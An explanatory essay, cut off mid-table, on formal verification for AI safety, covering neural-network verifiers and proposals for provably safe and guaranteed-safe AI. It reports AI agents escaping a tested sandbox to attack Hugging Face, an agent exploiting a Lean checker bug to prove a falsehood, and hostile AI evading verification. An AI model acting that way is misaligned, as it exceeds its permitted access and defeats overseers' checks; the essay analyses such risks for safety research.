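# Arguments for formal verification as a route to AI safety guarantees

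## What a proof adds to testing, and what has been proved about neural networks

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, usually with a computer checking the proof. Chip designers and the builders of some operating systems have relied on it for decades. More recently, some researchers have proposed it as a way to make AI safe. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, hold that proof is the only path to AI that people can control. Sanjit Seshia, a verification researcher at Berkeley, and David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and has directed a research programme on safe AI at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, call for guarantees that hold relative to an explicit model of the world. Critics doubt that anyone can write the right requirement, or a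 good enough model, for a system that acts among people. Much of this dispute depends on what exactly one proves, about which object, and under which assumptions. Small neural networks are a good place to start because these questions have clear answers there.

### The question and its possible answers

A verification problem consists of a system S, an environment E in which it runs, and a specification φ, which is the requirement written in a formal language. The question is whether S, running in E, satisfies φ, written S ∥ E ⊨ φ. A "yes" comes with a proof, and a "no" comes with a counterexample, which is a particular input or course of events on which S violates φ.

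E is easy to overlook. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives two ordinary examples: for a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system, and for a controller it might be a model of the physical surroundings that the controller acts on. Writing E down makes the assumptions explicit. If the real operating system departs from the model, the theorem remains true but no longer applies to the machine on the desk. Seshia and colleagues, in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), list five challenges for verifying AI, and three of them are simply the three ingredients: modelling the environment, writing the specification and modelling the system. (The other two concern computing power for the search and methods for building systems correctly in the first place.)

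Finding a proof can take an enormous search by complicated software, but checking one is much easier. A proof checker is a small, trusted program that checks whether each step of a proof is valid. The result is the same whether a person, a search program or an untrusted AI wrote the proof.

A verification method is sound if it never wrongly reports "safe", and complete if it always settles the question, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. For safety purposes, an unsound method is worse than an incomplete one because people act on a "safe" verdict.

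### Testing in numbers

If a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After a million such tests, the bound is about three failures per million inputs. Lowering it to one per billion would take about three billion tests, all without a failure.

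That bound also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests, but an adversary can choose the inputs. If one image in a trillion fools a classifier, random testing will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who can search for weak points near a given image may find it quickly. A proof covers every input in a stated region, including such rare failures, but no inputs outside it.

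Testing still has one advantage over proof because a test runs the actual system, including its chips and rounding errors, whereas a proof is about S, a description of the system.

### A network with two units

Most of the networks below use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z): it passes a positive number through and turns a negative one into zero. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two such units, and the output

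y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x).

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1. Testing a thousand points would find no counterexample, but it would not show that y stays at or below 1 between them.

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. As x runs from 0 to 1, both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x stay between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method does not account for the two units sharing an input and never both being positive.

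Splitting the problem at x = 1/2 recovers that fact. If x ≤ 1/2, the left-hand unit outputs 0 and the other outputs 1 − 2x, which is at most 1. If x ≥ 1/2, the right-hand unit outputs 0 and the other outputs 2x − 1, again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1.

This example can also be handled without splitting, using a method close to what the best current tools do. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to the two units gives upper bounds of x and 1 − x, which add up to 1. Because these bounds are functions of the input, they preserve the connection between the units, which is lost when the bounds are constants.

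Larger networks are harder to verify. Each ReLU is either on or off, so n of them have 2ⁿ on/off patterns (about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units), and the network is a linear function only within a single pattern. If every unit has its own input, as in ReLU(2x₁ − 1), ReLU(2x₂ − 1) and so on, then all 2ⁿ patterns occur, and later layers can combine the outputs so that no pattern can be ruled out in advance. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

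### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The networks that Katz and colleagues went on to verify had 300 ReLUs each. They were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers had first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and then found that 45 small networks could do the same job in under three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all of them had gone well and fairly represented real flying, the 3/n rule would still allow for up to two failures per million encounters.

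Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. It encodes the network and the negation of the property as constraints, then searches for a network input that satisfies them all. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. To avoid checking 2ⁿ cases, the algorithm gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and lets them be temporarily inconsistent while it repairs violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after that ReLU has needed five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest.

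The team used Reluplex to check ten properties. One stated that if the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. Another stated that the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is straight ahead. Reluplex proved it for 42 networks in under eight hours. It could not prove or disprove one of the ten properties.

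In one network, the search instead found an input on which the advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. In 35 networks, the search correctly found violations of a different property, but the team later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the specification needed correcting.

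Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, the main property studied in the field today. A network is δ-locally-robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. Proof time rises steeply with δ. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. Reluplex also computed with rounded numbers. The program checked for accumulated error, but the team said this did not guarantee a sound result.

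Its successor, Marabou, handles other kinds of units and network shapes and can spread the work over many processors (*The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version by a team largely from Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Clark Barrett, who worked on all three systems, belongs to the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning, one of the main academic groups doing this research.

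### Where the tools stood in 2026

Researchers have compared their tools each year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The latest round, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), had thirteen tools and 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like those above with splitting and runs on graphics processors. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems.

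Verification of the aircraft networks has become much faster. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, many in about two seconds. The set includes the property on which Reluplex had run out of time. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, but a change from days to seconds comes mostly from better algorithms.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to small changes across all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18. davidad had cited proofs about VGG16 from an earlier round when arguing that verification requires access to the network's weights but no understanding of "how failure happens". If he is right, this matters a good deal for AI safety, because nobody has a full list of the ways a system can go wrong. He also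 wrote that he did not expect existing methods of this general kind to scale well, and that AI would have to help search for the proofs.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, as the results for α,β-CROWN show:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property holds | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual network for small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
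| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The transformer row is relevant to large language models, which use the same architecture, but the transformers tested were tiny. They were deliberately shallow and narrow, with the usual normalisation step replaced by an easier one, and the changes to the image were at most one brightness level in 255. The best-known tool left more than a third of the problems open, though the benchmark's designers had removed the easiest ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That figure is hard to trust because the designers had also removed almost every problem with a known counterexample. They acknowledge that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose a tool that wrongly returns "safe".

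Training networks with verification in mind makes them easier to verify but less accurate. One set of verification problems used image classifiers that their maker had trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one such network labelled 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would keep the correct label when each colour value changed by up to 2 levels in 255. At 8 levels, the figures for another network of the same design were 57% and 35%. Across six networks, about 5% of the verification attempts exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds.

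The word "proved" in these results depends on software that can make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from a single unfinished tool with a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples, but the winner also gave one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, though its makers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such check yet for a verdict of "holds". The organisers describe proofs that an independent checker could confirm as a longer-term goal, so for now the user has to trust a large and fast-changing program. S also differs from the real system because many of the algorithms reason about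 exact real numbers, while the network runs on rounded ones.

### Language models

The sentence classifiers in the table come closest to a language-model safety property. Some decide whether a user is asking "are you a robot?", and others classify medical questions to a chatbot. The method takes a sentence, generates variants with the same meaning, uses an existing language model to convert each one into a list of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box that contains them all. The tool then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The property failed in 61% of cases, and the tool found a counterexample each time. Where the property held, the proof covers the small classifier within the box, but not the language model that did the conversion or any paraphrase that lands outside the box. Some points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence.

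Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a complete language model, GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, focusing mainly on its inner workings rather than its output. An attention head is a part of a transformer that sets how much each word draws on the others. They asked whether the word a head draws on most stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input words. Earlier research had found that two heads in the first layer both spot repeated names. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, for changes of up to 0.0005, the method certified one of these heads every time and the other in under 2% of cases. At 0.002, certification failed for both. By their own calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so any actual edit to the text would be larger. Their results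 for deeper layers and for the whole model also depend on an error term that they estimated by sampling and then enlarged for safety, which is sensible engineering but not strict proof. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and today's leading models are far larger.

One alternative to proving a property for every input is to bound the probability of an unsafe output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, arguing that work on certifying transformers has concentrated on robustness to adversarial changes and neglected the chance of rare unsafe outputs. A sound bound would still be a guarantee, but it would require a stated source of inputs and a definition of "unsafe".

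### What the proof is about

"Small changes to this image do not change its label" can be written in one line of mathematics that refers only to the network, an image and a number δ. TheLABEL need not be right. "This system does no harm" cannot be written this way, because a definition of harm would have to refer to people and things outside the system, so E would have to describe them too. A gap between a network's outputs and their effects already exists for ACAS Xu, where the theorems concern the advice that the networks give. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that aircraft which follow the advice avoid collisions, which requires a model of how aircraft move.

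All the results so far are proofs about the trained network itself. This is the most direct approach, and the one that scales worst with network size.

One can instead prove something about a single output of the network, such as a program it has written or a plan it proposes. The network can then be arbitrarily large and opaque, because the checker examines only the output and its proof. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it meets a specification. Some proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" take a similar approach and would check an AI's plans against a model of the world. The difficult part is then defining E and φ. A program that sorts a list has an obvious specification and depends on almost nothing in its environment, while a plan for running a power grid needs a complex specification and a detailed model of its environment.

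Proofs can also cover the software and hardware around the AI. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), point to seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that its developers have checked mathematically against a formal specification, with a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. They suggest building AI on such verified foundations, and also verifying the design of the AI itself where it consists of separate components. It may then be practical, they write, to prove that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids modelling the real environment. That knowledge may be wrong, however. A proof about the kernel can rule out a faulty operation by the operating system, but an AI running on it can still do damage through operations that the specification permits.

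## The case that proof is the only path to controllable AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to extend proofs like seL4's from the operating system to every program that runs on powerful hardware, and to any machine through which a program could do serious harm. They call this the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do). Their argument has roughly six steps:

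1. Safety has to hold against an adversary more intelligent than any person, because the AI itself may be hostile or someone malicious may control it.
2. No adversary, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.
3. Proofs are hard to find but cheap to check, so people can rely on proofs that they did not write and could not follow.
4. AI will soon find the proofs automatically.
5. If a safety property has no proof, there is a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may well find that way.
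6. Powerful hardware should therefore run only proof-carrying code and refuse everything else.

Step 1 rules out relying on tests, because an adversary looks for the cases the tests missed. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, discuss an incident that supports this step. In July 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents on hacking exercises in an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents chained several unknown vulnerabilities and got out through the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were not superintelligent, so this concern does not depend on assumptions about future AI.

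Step 3 depends on the proof checker being small. Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has a 300-line Python checker that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Its users have to understand those lines and the specification, but not the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

Some widely used checkers are more complicated and have had bugs. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a proof language popular with mathematicians, fixed four faults that could have let it accept an invalid proof. AI helped find all four, and according to Kang and Kim, an OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a falsehood in two ways. From a falsehood one can prove anything, including that a dangerous program is safe. Running each proof through a second, independently written checker makes such bugs much less likely to matter, but a hostile AI that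 supplies proofs would have a strong incentive to look for them.

### Proof-carrying code and provable contracts

In proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, a program comes with a proof that it meets a required specification. Before the program runs, the recipient's checker confirms that the proof is valid for that exact program and specification, so the recipient does not have to trust the supplier. Necula proposed the method for modest properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another). Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can now extend it to much richer specifications.

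Formal verification protects nobody if an attacker can run unverified code on another machine, so the scheme also needs hardware that enforces it. This secure hardware, called a provable contract, permits an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. The term comes from the "smart contracts" that enforce payment rules on a blockchain, and provable contracts would similarly enforce rules for graphics processors, drones and laboratory equipment.

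Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their scheme with the example of a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. Under the scheme, processors would not run an AI program without a safety certificate, and the design software would produce only designs that it could prove safe for people. The DNA synthesiser would not operate, and the drones would not take off, without a proof of safety. The attackers would have to get past all of these checks.

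They do not give a specification for the synthesiser, and what a proof would guarantee depends heavily on it. A machine can easily check that an order carries a licensed laboratory's signature and that the sequence is not on a forbidden list. Proving that a piece of DNA cannot hurt anyone would require a formal model of human biology. Omohundro has suggested starting with existing rules, such as those for biohazard laboratories, and putting them into a form that a computer can check. This is far more practical, but it would prove only that the order followed the rules, which may have gaps.

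The hardware would also protect against tampering, for instance by erasing its cryptographic keys when it detects an attempt. A processor could require a steady supply of digital tokens to run, so a regulator could shut down an AI by withholding them. Further contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by setting a voting procedure. Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then AI processors and the factories that make them.

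Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs that run under this regime to be ordinary code with proofs, because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify. Networks would still do the learning, since their great advantage is that training can improve all their parameters together in small steps. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this advantage ends when training does. AI would then turn what the network had learned into code with a proof, and they expect little or no loss of performance.

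Training is a problem for the scheme, though, because it means running an unverified network on hardware that is supposed to block unverified networks. The rules would need an exception for training, presumably with a proof that nothing can leave the training run except through the checker.

### Does a missing proof mean that an attack exists?

Step 5 supports the claim that proof is the "only" path, and Tegmark and Omohundro base this step on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under the theorem, a sentence of first-order logic has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. A sentence with no proof is therefore false in at least one such structure.

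That structure need not be the machine one cares about. Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem implies that, for any reasonable set of axioms, some programs with unlimited memory are safe but cannot be proved safe from those axioms. The completeness theorem then guarantees a structure in which such a program does something unsafe, but only after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary whole number, so no attacker could ever reach the failure.

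Tegmark and Omohundro add that real computers have only finitely many states, and this does repair the inference. One can describe a finite machine so completely that every structure fitting the description is a copy of it. If a safety property has no proof from that description, it fails on that machine. The argument no longer needs Gödel, because a list of every state the machine can reach either contains a violation or proves that there is none.

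A machine with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof that lists every state may therefore exist but be too long for anyone to write down. Checking it would also take a lot of computation, because the 300-line checker still has to read the whole proof.

Some systems have much shorter proofs. Suppose a program with 300 bits of state controls the two doors of an airlock in a biohazard laboratory and must never let both be open at once. If both doors start closed, and every instruction that opens one first checks that the other is closed, then no step can lead from a permitted state to a forbidden one. Checking each instruction once is therefore enough to cover all 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A condition that every step preserves is called an invariant.

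A safe system may not have an invariant that makes its safety easy to prove. A violation is often easy to demonstrate with a single bad input, but there may be no short proof that no bad input exists. Most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, and if they are right, the shortest proofs of some true statements of this kind grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the system. So engineers who fail to find a proof cannot conclude that a bad input exists.

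An attack can also exist but be infeasible to find. Someone could open a lock that uses a 128-bit key by guessing the key, so it is strictly false that nobody can get in without being told it. But trying every key at a billion billion guesses per second would take about ten trillion years. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this difficulty themselves, because their contracts check cryptographic signatures, which an attacker could in principle guess.

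Finally, the theorem is about a description of the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip, and a rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic would not cover the capacitor, and they list this gap among the problems still to solve. Kang and Kim make the same point about the July escape. OpenAI had tested its environment on the assumption that the component with internet access only fetched software packages, but the agents could also make it send other requests. A valid proof based on that assumption would not have stopped the agents from getting out.

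The remaining claim in step 5, that a guarantee against every possible attack requires a proof, is nearly true by the definition of "guarantee". This does not show that every system without a proof will fail, or that no other method could make failure very unlikely.

### The cryptographic assumption

A digital signature lets a machine confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A provable contract would need signatures to recognise authorised users, approved software and changes to the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro take theoretical cryptography as their model of rigour, but its theorems about signatures are conditional. A typical one states that anyone who could forge a signature in a feasible time could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, and a proof would imply that P ≠ NP, a major unproven conjecture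 in computer science. The evidence for its hardness comes from a form of testing, in which capable people have tried to solve the problem and failed.

AI has begun to change that evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, describes how an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review but had not been deployed. The model took about 60 hours to find the attack, which halves the effective key size. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

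In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that tests of unreleased models at each company had found flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws are mathematical and "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics.

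If a provable contract had relied on one of the weak schemes, its security theorem would still be true, because the theorem assumes the problem is hard. But an attacker who knew the weakness might get past the contract. Step 2 would not prevent this, because nobody had proved forgery impossible. Some authentication methods do not need this assumption, but they require both sides to share secret keys in advance and keep replacing them, which would be difficult to do for all the world's processors and DNA synthesisers.

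### Theorems that point the other way

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of safety for advanced AI. They usually begin with Rice's theorem of 1953. It shows that if some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited memory and that the algorithm has to handle all of them.

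Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because people can design systems so that their safety is provable. This reply succeeds against Rice's theorem, because the lack of a universal method does not prevent a proof about the airlock. Kang and Kim, who use a related theorem of Turing's, also recommend that engineers design any system containing an AI agent to have a safety proof before deployment. This means rejecting some designs that are safe but have no proof. The theorems do not show whether the remaining designs can do everything people want from AI.

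In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) combines Rice's theorem with others to argue that no verifier for general AI can be sound, complete and efficient. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search could verify one fixed, finite system, though the search may be infeasible. The stronger result is that when an AI can rewrite itself with almost no restrictions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next version will be safe, even if the current one is. Hardware that loads a new version only with a proof of its safety avoids this problem, because an AI that cannot prove its next version safe has to keep running the current one. Gumbau Mezquita regards proof-carrying code as a sacrifice, but Tegmark and Omohundro are willing to make it.

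The same paper contains a theorem that an AI can evade any "bounded verification scheme". These schemes only observe what a system does on finitely many inputs, so they are tests. The theorem does not apply to the airlock proof, which works from the program's instructions.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should obey as one string x. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan's theorem is that, for any fixed, sound set of axioms, no statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n" can be proved once n is large enough. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the x it mentions, which would contradict the claim that x has high complexity.

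This argument depends entirely on the second half of the statement. If the policy only requires the output to begin with a 0, anyone can prove compliance by checking the first digit, however complex the rest is. So Hasan's further conclusion, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity, does not follow. Hasan ends by recommending that each output come with its own proof, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

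### The forecast about finding proofs

The forecast in step 4 has held up well. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system from Meta that had proved 82.6% of theorems from the Metamath library, up from 56.5% for an OpenAI system two years earlier. These theorems were about mathematics rather than software, though, and people had already proved them.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Tegmark, directly tests whether language models can write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, a task it calls "vericoding". The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, mostly for single functions. Each model usually had five attempts and saw the error messages from its last failure. The success rate was 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The problem sets differed, and the tools for Dafny and Rust fill in many proof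 steps automatically, so the gap partly reflects how much of the proof the model had to write. On the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

The 27% figure for Lean soon looked out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 of the better-quality Lean specifications. The model solved 24.6% in the original set-up with reasoning off. When Yao turned reasoning on, let the model build on its earlier attempts, and gave it a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% with up to ten calls to the model per problem and 95.0% with up to fifty. These results are not directly comparable with the 27%, which covered a larger and more mixed set, but most of the improvement on the 423 problems clearly came from a better set-up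 and more attempts. Yao concludes that the field needs harder problems drawn from modern code.

Mathematics has gone further still. Anthropic reported in 2026 that dozens of Claude agents, following a known human proof, had taken 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and took about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output. Later that year, Claude helped to prove a new result, the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof in 17 million lines of Lean on November 20, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few people in 2023 would have expected proofs of this size so soon, and no one has to read them line by line to know that they are correct.

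In both cases the statement to prove was short, and mathematicians already agreed on what it meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program also confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard library. Software specifications are less reliable. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy, either because a translation had lost a condition or because the human author had left one out. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes a similar point about cryptography, where a Lean proof is highly sensitive to how the theorem is formulated, and human experts often have to check it.

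### Extracting code from networks

Researchers have made much less progress in turning large networks into verified code. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested two ways to do it. A model could write out what it has learned as a program, much as a physicist writes down a law of motion, but they worried that this might require AGI, by which time it could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could work out the model's algorithms from its parameters, using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. The certified results on GPT-2 small show that this field is still far from producing a verified replacement for a whole language model.

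In a talk two years later, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that one can extract grows with its intelligence. He noted that cats cannot write programs, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. The conjecture may be right, but he did not report a large network that anyone had converted into code. The vericoding results do not test the conjecture, because the models started from specifications written for them. His team's project to verify the messaging app Signal does not test it either, because people designed the app.

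It is also unclear what to prove about the extracted code. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of what machine learning does better than hand-written programs are translation, image generation and conversation, and nobody has a formal definition of a good translation. One could prove that an extracted translator always finishes and never opens a network connection. One could also try to prove that it gives the same outputs as the original network, but then it would reproduce the network's mistakes and any hidden harmful behaviour. A proof would be much more useful for Tegmark's example in the talk, a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, because physics and a clear target supply most of the specification.

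## The case for guarantees relative to a model of the world

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry use driving as their running example. A car in traffic shares the road with people whose next move nobody can predict exactly. The authors look for assumptions about traffic under which they can prove the car safe, rather than trying to prove it safe whatever happens, and they want the car to check those assumptions as it drives. Their stated goal became more modest between the 2016 abstract, which called for "provably correct" systems, and the 2020 version, which asks for "strong, ideally provable, assurances" of correctness.

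### Five challenges on the road

Modelling the environment comes first. Engineers who verify a device driver can usually let its environment do anything within a few constraints, including things it would never do in practice. This works badly for a car. If the model allows every other driver to swerve at any moment, almost any moving car can crash, and the verifier produces many counterexamples that would never occur. Seshia and colleagues propose finding an assumption about the environment that is enough to guarantee that the car meets its specification and that the car can monitor.

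Suppose a car follows another at 30 metres per second, takes one second to react, and brakes at 6 m/s². If assumption A states that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², a gap of 49 metres is provably enough to avoid a collision, because the front car travels at least 56 metres before it stops and the follower travels 105. If the front car hits a wall and stops dead, A is false, and the follower needs a gap of 105 metres. The follower's sensors would detect the sudden stop too late to prevent a collision. Monitoring works better for assumptions that fail gradually, such as one about visibility.

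Specifications are also hard to write. No formula over pixels defines a pedestrian, so nobody can write an exact specification for the network that recognises them. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. This requirement is easy to write down, and it allows the network to make mistakes as long as they never bring the car too close to anything. But the proof still has to account for how often the network misses a pedestrian, so part of the difficulty moves from the specification to the model of the system.

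That model is hard to build for a large network, especially one that keeps learning after release. The proposed solution is to replace the network in the proof with a simpler description that includes its uncertainty, for example a range for each probability instead of a single number.

Even with all three ingredients, the computation may be impossible. A car combines discrete decisions with continuous motion, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system ever reaches a given state, even when the motion follows linear equations. Seshia and colleagues therefore want tools that return not only a yes or no but also a number, such as how close the car comes to breaking the rule. A program can then search for the scenario with the worst number, although this is still testing.

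The remaining challenge is to build the system correctly from the start. In one method, a learning program proposes a controller, a second program looks for a case where it breaks the specification, and the learner uses that case to improve. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this can be enough for driving, so they would add protection while the car runs. In a design called Simplex, a complicated controller normally drives and a simple, verified one takes over when something goes wrong. The proof has to show that the switch always comes early enough for the backup to keep the car safe, but it does not have to cover how the complicated controller works.

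### davidad's Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, applied similar ideas to far more powerful AI. He wanted a system that could end the period in which someone might build a catastrophically dangerous AI, without causing a catastrophe itself. His plan separates modelling the world, planning and acting, which a single trained network often combines:

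1. AI tools draft a formal model of the relevant parts of the world from scientific data, and people review each piece, much as programmers review code. Some tools look for events that the model allows but that would surprise an expert, since these may point to errors.
2. Other tools help people express, in the language of the model, what they want and what must not happen. Some of these look for outcomes that meet the stated wishes but that people would reject.
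3. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, produces policies (rules for choosing actions) inside the model. A verified simulator confronts them with the worst cases that the model allows.
4. A bargaining procedure chooses among policies that favour different people's wishes, and the people's representatives decide whether to deploy the result.
5. A verified algorithm checks the policy against the safety requirements throughout the model. AI can speed up this check but cannot affect its correctness.
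6. The policy runs for a limited period, perhaps some decades, so that it does not fix the future permanently.

The world model in this proposal is a set of probability distributions, and the policy has to be safe under all of them. A commenter on the post explained the hope that if an untrusted AI tries to get a harmful plan past people unnoticed, at least one distribution in the set will reveal the harm, and the plan will fail the check. But the set must not be too large, or no useful plan will pass.

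Training on human feedback, by contrast, relies on people's ratings of an AI's outputs. davidad considered human judgement of outcomes "buggy and inconsistent", and human judgement of plans even worse. A network that does well in training may also behave differently in new situations. A check that covers everything the world model allows would catch this, whatever the cause. davidad thought it would be enough to check a property that ruled out some of the worst outcomes and secured a basic standard of living, without a formula for everything people value. He compared such properties to laws.

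He also argued that if one of the plan's main assumptions were false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". The argument is convincing for the proof search, because a failed search produces no proof and the policy stays switched off. It is less convincing for the world model, since reviewers can approve a model that leaves out an important mechanism, and the proof may then succeed because of the omission.

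In March 2024 davidad added a note to the post calling it "largely outdated" by his thesis for the Safeguarded AI research programme, though he still considered the programme an open agency architecture.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Two months later, advocates of both versions of the argument published a common framework, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Dalrymple is davidad, and his co-authors include Seshia, Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett. The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides an auditable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on a probability instead of a plain "yes".

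The paper grades each component. For world models, the levels are roughly as follows:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
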